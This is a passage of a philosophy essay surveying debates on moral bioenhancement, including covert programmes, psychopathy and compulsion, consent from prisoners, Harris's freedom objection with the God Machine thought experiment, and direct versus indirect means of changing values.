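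Crutchfield also argues that covert enhancement damages autonomy less than open enhancement. People who knew that the state had given them new values would find it hard to embrace those values as their own, while people who did not know would have no reason to doubt them. Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, disputes this and also questions whether moral enhancement is a public health matter. According to Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, Zambrano argues that people who know about the treatment can decide whether to accept or reject the values it gives them. Crutchfield defended both of his claims in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). He replied that the treatment would not work if people could simply reject the new values.

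Austin-Eames doubts that anyone could shed a deep value just by learning where it came from. A father who discovered that someone had manipulated him into loving his children would probably go on loving them. Austin-Eames prefers openness for the simpler reason that only someone who knows about a programme can refuse it. She may be fined or imprisoned, but she can decide whether refusing is worth the penalty. If the programme is secret, she can't make that decision, and her ignorance doesn't give her more liberty, just as a tenant doesn't have more privacy because she hasn't noticed her landlord reading her letters.

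Austin-Eames also asks how much safety the secrecy would add. If the British government had disguised Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines, it could have ruined trust in vaccination for little gain, since only about 3% of people in the UK were refusing the Covid-19 vaccine in the summer of 2021. The example is weaker against Crutchfield because the selection problem implies that people who refused moral enhancement would be unusually dangerous. If only 3% refused but a would-be mass killer were among them, missing that person would matter a great deal. But nobody has estimated the difference in risk, and Austin-Eames reasonably says that a government would need such an estimate before deceiving everyone.

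A secret on this scale would also be hard to keep. Crutchfield suggests that the people running the programme might keep it better if they had taken the treatment themselves, since they would be more motivated to do what is right. But an official who had become more honest might equally feel obliged to tell the public. Because the treatment would not appear in anyone's records, a doctor who saw a child with a strange side effect would not know to suspect it.

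Crutchfield acknowledges that his argument can be reversed. If compulsory enhancement ought to be covert, and covert enhancement is unacceptable, then enhancement ought not to be compulsory. The reversed argument seems better. The case for compulsion requires that a treatment works and that nothing else can prevent catastrophe. It is much less certain that both conditions will ever hold than that a government should not secretly drug its citizens' children.

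### Psychopathy as the hard case

Specker and colleagues urged bioethicists to discuss treatments for particular moral pathologies instead of speculating about enhancing all of humanity. Psychopathy is an obvious candidate, since people with the condition tend to lack guilt and empathy. Psychologists usually diagnose it with the 20-item Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, for which Yoon's *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (2024) gives a threshold score of 30. The selection problem is also most severe for psychopathy, because the condition removes much of the usual motive for seeking treatment.

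In 2017, Elvio Baccarini and Luca Malatesti argued that the state could justify compulsory treatment to psychopaths by appealing to reasons they already have. *Commentary: The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (Sirgiovanni and Garasic, 2020) sets out their argument and replies to it. The argument starts from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's idea of open justification, which requires that a demand made of someone be justified by her own beliefs and preferences. A psychopath wants other people to cooperate so that she can exploit them, so she has reason to want other psychopaths treated. But she shares their relevant traits, and anyone who prescribes something for others must accept it for herself unless she can justify to them a relevant difference. Her own reasons therefore support treating her too, whether or not she would sincerely say so.

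Sirgiovanni and Garasic reply that a psychopath follows a "Dark Rule", which permits her to treat others in ways she would not like to be treated. They cite a brain-imaging study in which psychopaths responded normally to pictures of bodily injuries when they imagined the injuries as their own, but not when they imagined them as someone else's. To someone with this outlook, no difference could be more relevant than the one between "me" and "them".

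The disagreement is about who must find the difference convincing. "Because it's me" would not persuade the other psychopaths, and Baccarini and Malatesti require a difference that she can justify to others. But a psychopath need not care about justifying herself to anyone. If the state insists that she must, it relies on a demand for impartiality that she does not share, so the justification no longer comes from within her outlook. Sirgiovanni and Garasic seem to have the stronger argument here. A state might still be entitled to treat her by force, but it would have to give reasons of its own, such as public safety.

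Sirgiovanni and Garasic think those reasons would fail as well. Laws that permit treatment without consent often require that the patient lack mental capacity and that the treatment not be too intrusive. Psychopaths' rational judgement is unimpaired, and altering someone's moral character is about as intrusive as a treatment can be. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so a broad programme could include ruthless lawyers and politicians who have committed no crime. Sirgiovanni and Garasic add that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), along with UN reports from 2008 and 2019, challenges even the accepted grounds for involuntary treatment and supports informed consent in every case. They conclude that if a psychopathic offender refuses treatment, the state may imprison him or admit him to a psychiatric facility, but may not alter his moral character.

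Yoon also opposes compulsion. Finding psychopaths who have committed no crime would mean testing the whole population, which would be expensive, invade people's privacy and stigmatise those it identified. It would also pick out harmless people. The neuroscientist James Fallon discovered from a scan that his brain showed the psychopathic pattern, but he had a loving childhood and has never been violent. For offenders, Yoon appeals to a right to mental integrity. He imagines a prisoner who refuses treatment even though he knows it would improve his chance of parole. Keeping his character evidently matters a great deal to him, and since prison already protects the public from him, Yoon thinks the state should respect his refusal.

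### Offers to prisoners

An offer of earlier release might persuade a prisoner to take a moral enhancement even if he has no wish to become a better person. According to Yoon, the bioethicists Hübner and White argue that psychopathic prisoners cannot validly consent to deep brain stimulation on such terms. They claim that psychopaths are satisfied with who they are, so treatment relieves no suffering and gives them no medical benefit. Without a medical benefit, they argue, only the reward explains the prisoners' consent, so it is not voluntary.

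Yoon disputes each step. Some research suggests that psychopaths will commit themselves to programmes that help them control their behaviour. If doctors can diagnose psychopathy as a disorder in someone who feels fine, treating it can presumably benefit that person. And even if the prisoner gains only his freedom, that is a sensible thing to want. Yoon considers it paternalistic to insist that he may consent only for medical reasons.

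The last reply is the strongest. People can agree to do unpleasant jobs for money without enjoying the work. Similarly, the prisoner's consent can be valid, and his choice rational, even though he has no second-order desire to change. But he must understand that if the treatment worked, he might start to feel guilt about what he had done to his victims, perhaps for the rest of his life. An official who described the treatment only as a route to parole would be leaving out its main effect.

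Whether offering treatment to a prisoner or defendant is coercive depends on what happens if he refuses. Suppose a prisoner serving ten years can apply for parole after six. If the prison tells him that treatment might help his application, and refusing would leave his prospects unchanged, he has gained an option. But if a judge tells a defendant before sentencing that he will get ten years with the drug or fifteen without it, and ten is the sentence he deserves, the extra five years are a threat. Yoon therefore recommends that nobody propose treatment until the sentence is fixed.

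Yoon also distinguishes between two offers a prison might make to a psychopathic prisoner. It could promise him parole a set number of months after treatment, or tell him that the parole board will assess his improvement and risk of reoffending, as it does for other prisoners. Yoon accepts the assessment but considers the promise excessive, because other prisoners cannot get the same deal. That makes the promise unfair to them, but it does not make the prisoner's acceptance less voluntary. A better objection is that a guaranteed date might tempt him so strongly that he ignores the risks of treatment. The assessment also has a weakness, because he can benefit from merely appearing to improve, and psychopaths are known for charm and dishonesty.

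Yoon admits that a system based on treatment might keep psychopaths who refuse it isolated for a long time, perhaps almost permanently, because they had not shown that they had reformed. He has in mind measures such as hospital orders, which send an offender to a psychiatric hospital instead of prison. Parole boards could become stricter for the same reason, and a genuine offer would then become a threat even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose that before the drug existed, the board would have released our prisoner after six years. Once most prisoners like him take it, the board comes to see untreated men as bad risks and keeps him for all ten. He is now worse off for refusing than he would have been if nobody had invented the drug. To keep his choice voluntary, the board would have to judge him as it would have before the drug existed, even though treated men now looked much safer to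 release.

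## Harris's objection that moral enhancement removes the freedom to do wrong

Harris thinks there is no virtue in behaving well if one cannot behave badly. Suppose a parole board treats a prisoner fairly, he freely chooses to take a moral enhancement drug, and it works perfectly, so that he no longer wants to hurt anyone. His neighbours are safer and he may well be happier, but Harris would still ask whether he has lost something more valuable than what he gained.

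### The argument from Milton

Harris takes the phrase "freedom to fall" from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says of man: "I made him just and right, / Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris comments that God could have made falling impossible, but that even God could not have done so and left people free. He credits evolution, not God, with people's sense of justice, but he agrees with Milton that people know well enough what is right and are free to fail to do it. Without that freedom, he writes, good "cannot be a choice", and there is "no virtue in doing what you must."

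His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person acts virtuously only if she chooses to do good.
2. She chooses to do good only if she could have done wrong instead.
3. A treatment that directly alters her motives makes it impossible for her to do wrong.
4. Such a treatment therefore takes away her virtue along with her freedom.

Harris also thinks freedom is at least as precious as life, and hopes he would have the courage not to give it up to survive. He needs a claim like this to answer Persson and Savulescu, who defend moral enhancement as a means of survival.

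The third premise does not apply to education or cognitive enhancement. Harris approves of both because they improve people's grasp of what is right and leave them free to act on it or not. (In later papers he makes a different objection, that direct treatments bypass reasoning.) He also says he would welcome a treatment precise enough to do unequivocal good. But if the argument is sound, a perfectly precise drug ought to worry him most, because it would remove the freedom to do wrong most completely.

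### Does changing someone's motives make wrongdoing impossible?

Persson and Savulescu reject the third premise. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can be free if earlier causes fully determine what they do, and Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement does not reduce freedom on either view. If people can be free in that situation, moral enhancement only changes the causes, so that people more often do what they think good. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then a drug cannot fully determine them either, so people's freedom limits how well the drug can work.

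Persson and Savulescu's dilemma shows that a treatment doesn't destroy freedom merely by influencing what people do, but it doesn't show that no treatment could destroy it. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism still think some causes remove it. A man who signs a cheque under hypnosis has not signed it freely, so we still need to know whether a drug is more like hypnosis or a good upbringing. If freedom is instead incompatible with determinism, whatever keeps people's choices open presumably depends on their brains, and a drug might interfere with it.

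Their better reply is that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and would find wrongdoing impossible only in the way those people already do. Most parents could not bring themselves to poison their children, and nobody thinks this makes them less free than parents who could. Diéguez and Véliz (2017), in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, add that homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the last few centuries, thanks to better education, living standards and laws. Murder is now a more remote possibility for the average person, but it would be absurd to call him less free than his ancestors.

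Persson and Savulescu also claim that women are on average more altruistic than men. They argue that if women are no less free, making men equally altruistic would not make men less free. Harris agrees that women are no less free. But Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that a critic can accept that women are no less free and still object to enhancing men. On some theories, a person loses freedom when somebody else controls which desires she has, even if her desires are the same as those of someone who grew up with them.

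Their example of hormonal castration is weaker. They say it does not reduce a paedophile's freedom, because it weakens a desire to do something he is not legally free to do anyway. But Harris is concerned with the freedom to do wrong, and much wrongdoing is illegal. The man may be no less free after treatment, but not because the act is illegal.

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), Douglas argues that some treatments would make people freer. He imagines James, a judge who knows that he is harsher on African-American defendants and could take a drug to reduce the bias. After taking it, James could still choose to pass an unfair sentence, but he would be less likely to pass one against his better judgement. Douglas contrasts this with a treatment that gives someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity. He allows that this treatment might restrict her freedom,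 because the desire could act as a brute force on her true self.

Pugh reports that David DeGrazia, another philosopher who replied to Harris, counts a motive as a person's own if she identifies with it and does so mainly because of influences that she would not find alienating on careful reflection. James would presumably pass this test, since he already disapproves of his bias and would welcome the help, but a man who was secretly given the same drug in his tea might not.

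Harris has qualified his objection. Diéguez and Véliz quote a 2014 paper in which he says only that moral enhancement would remove "some significant measure of our freedom", and an earlier one in which he is sure that some forms would leave room for freedom. The third premise is certainly false of the treatments that researchers have tried so far. A volunteer whose bias score fell after a dose of propranolol could still have chosen to insult a foreigner.

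### Frankfurt's counterexample

A stronger treatment might make wrongdoing impossible. Harris's second premise would then matter more. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to the principle behind that premise. In Diéguez and Véliz's version, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and has arranged to manipulate Jones secretly if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he is surely responsible for it, because he did it for his own reasons and without Black's help.

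Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, apply the same idea to good deeds. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. If you think the matter over and decide rightly, the mechanism never operates. You were not free to decide wrongly, but you decided for the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve as much praise.

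Harris replied in his book *How to Be Good* that you would be like someone who is not free to leave a room because it is locked, though she doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu agree that she isn't free to leave but say that she still stays freely. Suppose she could check whether the door is locked but doesn't bother because she wants to stay anyway. They say it would be odd if whether she stayed freely depended on something she had freely chosen not to find out.

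In his answer, Harris gives cases in which people lose an option without noticing. The authorities cancel your passport, but you never try to travel. A seriously ill man hoards painkillers so that he can end his life if it becomes unbearable. Somebody replaces them with sugar pills, but he dies naturally without trying to use them. Harris loses his ability to speak Italian overnight and never has a reason to speak it again. He thinks each person has clearly been harmed.

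He is probably right, at least about the passport and the pills, but the cases do not support his second premise. Suppose a woman spends August looking after her sick father because she loves him, and never learns that border guards would have stopped her from going on holiday. Whoever cancelled her passport wronged her, but her kindness is as real as it would have been with a valid one. Harris has shown that people can lose a valuable liberty without trying to use it, but not that they lose their virtue with it.

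Harris may not mind. In a 2014 reply to Persson and Savulescu, quoted by Pugh, he says, "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." An argument based on liberty is easier to defend, but it loses much of the interest of the original argument, in which freedom mattered partly because virtue was impossible without it.

Pugh tries to make Harris's position consistent by interpreting it through Aristotle's view that people flourish by acting virtuously, not merely by having a good character. On this reading, a person's decisions must also make a difference to what happens, so she cannot flourish if a mechanism guarantees the good deed whatever she decides. Pugh doubts that responsibility requires this much. It may be enough that she controls whether she does the deed herself. For example, a lifeguard who pulls a child out of the sea has acted well even if a second lifeguard was already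 swimming towards them.

Not every lost option is as valuable as a passport. Diéguez and Véliz imagine Jane, who buys some chocolate in a shop that stocks 99 things. If the shop also stocked rat poison, which she has no use for, she would have a hundred things to choose from, but it would be silly to call her freer. The example suits someone who has no wish to do wrong, but it suits the prisoner less well because he used to want what the drug has removed.

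### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) extends the freaky mechanism to all of humanity. The God Machine is an immensely powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It does not intervene in lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing something worse can justify it.

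Savulescu and Persson, who invented the God Machine, accept that people under it would not be free to commit these crimes. They also say that it is not a moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. A man who hates his brother might resolve every morning to kill him and forget each time. The machine would protect the brother without making the man any better, and if it broke down, the man would kill him.

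Harris calls the machine horrific. He says it would stop people learning from their moral mistakes, and compares accepting it to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from cheating on their taxes, and that whatever a man might learn from torturing a child is not worth the child's suffering. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". They think the law is a better comparison than slavery, since it also restricts freedom to protect other people. They admit that the machine restricts freedom more, since people can break a law if they are prepared to risk the punishment.

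Harris's critics have the stronger argument here. As Douglas says, someone who sees a murder about to happen should stop it, even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil. It is hard to see why that freedom should be worth more when a computer intervenes than when a passer-by does.

Harris has a better objection to the machine itself. He argues that any computer able to make such moral judgements would have to think for itself, so it might reach conclusions its makers never intended. It might decide, for example, that beauty leads people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would also have the machine stop members from ever legalising the killing or torture of innocent people, so it would control the assembly on the gravest questions.

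Sparrow objects to that kind of power even if nobody abuses it. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means not being at another's mercy. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes all his life is still not free, because the master could stop him at any time. Sparrow thinks the God Machine could likewise make people unfree even if it never had cause to interfere with them. This account explains what law-abiding people lose better than Harris's does, since it does not assume they have any use for the option of murder.

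Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves, because they now say that moral enhancement only improves motivation but still defend the God Machine, which controls what people do. They answer in *Enharrisment* (2016) that the two are different. They say moral enhancement need not undermine freedom, and that the God Machine does undermine it but might be justified anyway, because freedom has to be weighed against other values such as well-being.

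That clears them of contradiction, but it leaves a problem for their case for moral enhancement. Their argument from catastrophe requires near certainty that catastrophe will be prevented, and a treatment that leaves people free to do wrong cannot provide that. The God Machine perhaps could, but by their own account it takes away freedom and makes nobody more moral.

### Little Alex

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, a very violent young man named Alex undergoes an extreme form of aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards he feels so sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention that he cannot carry it out. A chaplain protests that the treatment has taken away Alex's freedom to choose.

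Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, bases what he calls the Little Alex problem on this story. He denies the seemingly obvious claim that a world without moral evil would be better than one in which people are free to do evil and do it. He admits that this looks like a paradox, because it means that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. According to Pugh, Hauskeller's reasons are that people who engineer others to think and feel in a certain way gain control over them, that the treated person becomes a means to the end of morality, and that people may stop seeing one another as free and equal beings who can be guided by reasons.

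This gives Hauskeller an account, which Harris lacks, of why the freedom matters more than the harm its loss would prevent. But Alex may be a misleading example, because his treatment is cruel and also leaves him as vicious as before. Readers who recoil from it may be reacting to either flaw, and might not object to a painless treatment that made him sorry for his victims. Hauskeller's talk of means and ends also leaves out the people Alex attacks, whom Alex uses as means to his own amusement.

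Pugh distinguishes freedom of action, the freedom to do a particular thing, from freedom of choice, the freedom to decide what to do. The chaplain treats them as the same. The Ludovico technique removes only Alex's freedom of action, since he can still decide to hit someone and the nausea then stops him. Pugh imagines a revised technique that changes Alex's emotions or motives so that he never decides to hit anyone. That would restrict his freedom of choice. In a sense, it would also restrict what he could do, because nobody can use a freedom to act if he cannot form the wish to act.

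The original technique would not count as a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, because it does not improve Alex's motives, but the revised technique might. So if Harris's argument is about moral enhancement, it has to be about freedom of choice. Diéguez and Véliz read him this way, though they call it freedom of the will, and they point out that a drug puts no external obstacle in anyone's way. Harris writes sometimes of the freedom to choose wrong and sometimes of the freedom to do wrong, and Pugh thinks he regards the two as inseparable.

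If Harris values freedom of choice and freedom of action together, his objection is hard to reconcile with imprisonment. Prison removes much of a person's freedom of action, and some countries keep dangerous offenders locked up after they have served their sentences, purely to prevent further crimes. Pugh argues that anyone who objects to moral enhancement on grounds of freedom faces a dilemma. They must show that the freedom is valuable enough to outweigh the harm that enhancement would prevent, but not so valuable that restrictions most people accept would be wrong. A critic could avoid this dilemma by arguing that interfering with choice is much worse than interfering with action, but Harris can't easily say this if he values the two together.

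Under Pugh's distinction, the objection applies to few treatments. It applies to the God Machine, and it would apply to the revised technique if it were so strong that Alex could not decide to hit anyone, whatever reasons he had. It does not apply to a drug that makes a violent impulse easier to resist, because a man who takes the drug can still give in. The compassion pill would also preserve the freedom to do wrong, since the lawyer would be kinder on most days but could still decide to humiliate a trainee.

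### Giving up the option on purpose

Pugh discusses only treatment without valid consent, because he expects objections based on freedom to be strongest in such cases. But suppose Alex asked for the strong version of the revised technique because he was afraid of what he might do. He would still lose the ability to choose violence, and Harris would have to say whether Alex's request made a difference.

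Douglas gives the everyday example of a man who keeps cheating on his partners and restricts himself by telling his friends that he will never again go to a certain bar, so that he will be embarrassed if they see him there. He makes it embarrassing to act on his desires rather than trying to reason himself out of them, and most people would think this sensible. According to Pugh, Harris replies that such strategies are acceptable because the person adopts them deliberately, for reasons that he understands. Pugh observes that the same could be true of someone who chooses to take a drug.

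Consent arguably preserves what matters, because giving up an option can be an exercise of freedom. Alex would be acting on his own judgement of what sort of man he ought to be, and that judgement would explain his peaceful behaviour for years afterwards. If virtue needs a choice between good and evil, he has made one, and it may have been harder than the choices of people who have never wanted to hurt anybody. Similarly, we admire a drinker for pouring away his whisky, and we still admire him when he has none left to drink.

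On the other side, a person who consents to losing a freedom still loses it. A man who freely sells himself into slavery is a slave from then on. Alex's request shows that he was free when he made it, and it may mean that nobody has wronged him, but it does not show that he is free ten years later, when he sees a stranger attacking a child and cannot even consider using force. The drinker can buy another bottle, and the man in Douglas's example can walk into the bar and put up with the embarrassment, but Alex has no comparable way to go against his earlier decision. He is more like someone who signs a contract to bind his later self, except that people can break contracts.

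Both arguments seem right, because they concern different questions. Consent can make it permissible to take an option away from someone, and he can deserve credit for giving it up, but he is still not free to do what he can no longer choose.

The bioethicist Inmaculada de Melo-Martín put a related challenge to Hauskeller. People constantly shape themselves in ways that eventually close off some choices, and nobody finds this sinister, so she asked why anyone should object if they do it with a drug. Hauskeller finds the difference hard to define, but suspects that it has to do with time. Changing one's character by effort takes years, and at every stage a person can reconsider and go another way. This is a strong objection to a single irreversible operation, but a much weaker one to a dose that Alex could raise slowly over several years and lower again if he had doubts, although each increase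 might make the doubts less likely.

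## Direct and indirect means and whether bypassing reason defeats consent

Hauskeller's suspicion about time is part of a wider worry about whether a person understands why she changed. A woman who becomes kinder through years of effort usually does, but if a pill makes her kinder, she may know only that she took it. Bioethicists distinguish direct moral enhancement, which alters a person's motives without working through her reasoning, from indirect moral enhancement, which improves her reasoning and leaves the conclusion to her. Some critics object to direct enhancement even when the person has agreed to it.

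### Two ways to draw the line

Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, distinguishes direct from indirect enhancement by the enhancer's aim. An enhancement is direct if its purpose is to bring people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks correct. It is indirect if its purpose is to help people reach the correct ones more reliably, without specifying what those are. The distinction does not depend on whether the means are biological. A school that teaches pupils that stealing is wrong enhances them directly, while a drug that made people better at spotting contradictions would enhance them indirectly.

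Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?*, call an intervention direct if it changes the brain and thereby the person's thoughts, and indirect if it changes her thoughts and thereby her brain. They think this matters only because it tends to go with how much she has to do herself. They call interventions passive if they work by themselves and active if they need the person's effort, and they treat the difference as one of degree. A brain stimulator stops a Parkinson's patient's tremor without any effort on her part. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, a patient has to practise new ways of thinking from day to day. Neurofeedback, in which a patient watches a display of her own brain activity and learns to change it, is somewhere between the two.

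### Five treatments for a landlord

Suppose a landlord feels uneasy around foreigners and keeps finding excuses not to let flats to them. He thinks this is unfair and wants to stop. He could take a drug that dulls the unease. A hypnotist could suggest to him that he will feel relaxed when a foreigner comes to view a flat. An exposure therapist could have him spend more and more time with foreigners until the unease fades. He could watch a moving film about a refugee family looking for a home, or join a philosophy seminar on discrimination.

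| Treatment | Acts first on | What he has to do | Is the result fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Brain | Swallow it | Yes |
| Hypnosis | Mind | Listen and cooperate | Yes |
| Exposure therapy | Mind | Face what he dreads, repeatedly | Yes |
| Moving film | Mind | Watch and imagine | Largely, by the director |
| Philosophy seminar | Mind | Argue | No, if the teacher is fair |

Everyone would call the drug direct and a fair seminar indirect, but the cases between them are harder to classify. Exposure therapy takes a lot of effort, so Focquaert and Schermer would presumably put it near the active end of their scale. But it has a fixed goal, which makes it direct on Schaefer's definition, and it works more by repetition than by argument, since the landlord already believes that foreigners would make good tenants. Hypnosis uses words, as a seminar does, but the landlord does not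 weigh them.

*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (2024) quotes Sparrow's claim that a reader of Tolstoy arguably learns reasons to be less judgemental, whereas someone who takes a pill "has merely caused their sentiments to alter". It responds with the case of someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill that helps her learn from the book. Earp and colleagues, whom Kudlek quotes, likewise want drugs to have a "facilitating" rather than a "determining" role in moral learning.

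A film can also influence a viewer without giving him reasons. In an example of Douglas's that Pugh discusses, a man who wants to feel more sympathy for the global poor sets his television to flash pictures of poverty too briefly for him to notice. If he watched the same pictures in a documentary, they would give him something to think about.

### The argument from bypassing

The case against direct means can be set out in four steps:

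1. A value is a person's own only if she holds it for reasons that she can assess.
2. A direct intervention gives her a value without giving her any reasons for it.
3. The value is therefore not her own.
4. Consent to a change of values has to make the new values her own, so consent to a direct intervention fails.

The last step sets too high a standard for consent, which can be valid even if the patient never identifies with the result. At most, the argument shows that a patient can validly agree to a treatment and still end up with values that are not hers. That would be a serious drawback, and her doctor should mention it.

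The second step is true but misleading. A drug contains no reasons, but the person taking it may already have reasons to change. The landlord thinks his unease is unfair to would-be tenants, and he can still think so and examine why after the drug removes it. Focquaert and Schermer make a similar point. They call making psychopaths more fearful behaviour control, because it might improve their conduct without improving their grasp of right and wrong. But if someone understands right and wrong and is too impulsive to act on that understanding, reducing his impulsiveness may be a real moral enhancement.

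The argument is more persuasive against a drug that gives someone a conviction she had no reason to adopt. The lawyer considering the compassion pill falls between this case and the landlord's because her reasons conflict, and the pill would end her indecision without helping her decide which reasons are stronger.

She would still be able to reason afterwards, but that may not be enough. Schaefer points out that emotions and intuitions are part of reasoning, because people weigh them against other considerations and draw premises from them. An enhancer who alters a person's emotions or intuitions to get a particular result has "rigged the game", even if the person then deliberates as carefully as before. Schaefer suggests that it is best to hold a belief because of reasons, less good to hold it because of one's nature, and worst to hold it because of somebody else's will.

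Schaefer mainly objects to large programmes, whether a government or a private organisation runs them. Following John Stuart Mill, he argues that they would suppress the disagreement through which a society discovers its moral mistakes. Even uncontroversial aims such as justice or altruism would not avoid the problem, because the enhancer would have to decide what justice is and how much altruism morality demands. But he would let individuals enhance themselves directly to overcome weakness of will, which fits the landlord's case better than the lawyer's because the landlord has made up his mind.

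### One decision or many

A defender of direct means can reply that the decision to take a drug is itself reasoned. Douglas built his 2008 argument around a man called Smith, who can take a pill that weakens some emotion and so improves his motives. Nobody coerces him, the pill has no unwanted effects, and without it he would have some bad motives. Smith can reason about whether to take the pill before he takes it.

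Harris excuses the flashing pictures for the same reason he excuses the promise to avoid a bar, which is that the man chose them deliberately. Pugh observes that the man then reasons when he chooses the pictures, not when they affect him. If someone else had secretly adjusted the television, the pictures would have had the same effect without any reasoning on his part. Smith can likewise defend his pill on the ground that he chose it deliberately.

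Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that consent does not solve the problem, because a treatment that acts on a person's attitudes makes her a "passive recipient" even when she agrees to it. Someone in therapy can think about each change as it happens, and can accept it, reject it or stop the therapy. Someone who takes a drug to become more altruistic makes one decision and then waits for the drug to work.

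Being passive during an intervention doesn't normally make consent to it invalid. A patient under anaesthetic takes no part in her heart operation, and the consent she gave that morning is enough. But a heart operation has a fairly definite aim, while a change in someone's values can spread to other attitudes in ways nobody foresaw. Suppose the landlord's drug also makes him less wary of people who lie about their income. If exposure therapy had this effect, he could mention it in the third week and the therapist could change the exercises, but he can't adjust the drug's effects in this way once he has swallowed it.

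This is a good reason to divide the decision into smaller ones, but it does not rule out drugs, since a slowly rising dose would let the landlord, like Alex, decide in stages. Focquaert and Schermer themselves think that passive interventions can be ethical with the right safeguards. They would warn people beforehand that they may miss changes in themselves that others will notice, and offer counselling afterwards to point these changes out.

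Lara may also overrate effort. *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement*, Simon Gaus's comment on Focquaert and Schermer's article, calls such participation "either rare or worthless". It does seem rare, since most people owe their better qualities largely to parents, friends and luck, and nobody asked them to approve each change.

### Does more sympathy mean less reasoning?

Harris disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about what a drug that increases sympathy would do to moral reasoning. In *How to Be Good*, as quoted in Persson and Savulescu's 2016 reply, Harris describes such enhancement as "designed to bypass reasoning and act directly on attitudes". He also calls it "ethically otiose", because he thinks someone who feels little for the global poor only has to know what is right and that she ought to do it. If she knows this and still does nothing, he attributes her failure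 to weakness of will and recommends "stiffening the sinews".

Persson and Savulescu answer that weakness of will is a problem of motivation, so overcoming it can only mean strengthening motivation, which is what they propose. They also argue that better motivation requires moral reasoning and does not replace it. To sympathise with a person's suffering, for example, someone must first recognise it. They define enhancing sympathy as enabling people to feel more of it when they have reason to, so a drug that made people worse at recognising who was suffering could not enhance their sympathy. They accept that people sympathise more with suffering close at hand and that sympathy needs sound judgement to direct it.

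Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn shows why Harris should not rely so heavily on knowing what is right. Huck is travelling with Jim, a runaway slave, and believes he ought to turn him in, but he can't do it and blames his own weakness. Huck's sympathy was a better guide than his reasoning, and a stronger will would have led him to send Jim back to slavery. Schaefer, who takes the case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, thinks it is unusual and that considered judgements are generally more reliable than the impulses that override them.

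Persson and Savulescu are right about what a successful drug would have to be like, but this is partly a matter of definition, and the lawyer can't use it to work out whether the drug on her doctor's desk is a successful one. Harris's worry about actual drugs therefore remains. Suppose a magistrate takes a drug that doubles her capacity for sympathy. She may feel far more for the defendant weeping in front of her and hardly more for the victim who stayed at home. Her sentences would then be less fair than before, even though everything she feels is a response to real suffering.

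### The parity principle

Flashing pictures can bypass reasoning as well as any drug, so it may be a mistake to single out drugs. The philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle holds that we should treat interventions inside and outside the head alike unless we can find an ethically relevant difference. Pugh takes this to mean that we should compare their benefits and drawbacks, regardless of what kind of intervention they are. Hank Greely, whom Focquaert and Schermer quote, applies a similar idea to criminals. He sees "no qualitative difference" between changing an offender's brain with safe and effective drugs or surgery and changing it through punishment or therapy.

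Critics of direct means can accept the principle and look for a relevant difference between direct and indirect means. Focquaert and Schermer point to the person's active involvement. Pugh considers another difference, drawn from Jürgen Habermas's work on genetic enhancement. Habermas placed great value on communicative action, in which people deliberate together and each can challenge what the other says. Talking therapy allows this kind of exchange, since a client can tell her therapist that he has misunderstood her, but a drug does not.

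Pugh then describes a paint color called Baker-Miller pink. After studies suggested that merely seeing it made people less aggressive, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells pink for a time, and violent confrontations became less frequent. Nobody reasoned with the prisoners, and they made no effort to become calmer, yet most people do not find the paint sinister. Anyone who claims that drugs given without consent destroy something precious by bypassing reason must therefore either condemn the paint too or explain how the drugs differ.

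Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel suggest that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see that his cell is pink, but he can't resist the colour's effect unless he also knows what it is supposed to do to him. The same is true of many nudges, which present options in a way that makes people more likely to choose one of them. Lara objects only to nudges that exploit people's mental shortcuts, not to those that make them stop and think. For example, a website that asks "Are you sure?" before a large purchase gives the customer a chance to reason, while a pre-ticked box exploits her tendency to leave it ticked.

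The parity principle settles less than it seems to, because critics must name a difference between direct and indirect means but can still count a loss of control against an intervention. A drug that the landlord can stop taking halfway through would reduce his control only a little, while a secretly adjusted television would reduce it a great deal, even though only the drug acts directly on his brain.

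### What the public thinks of pills

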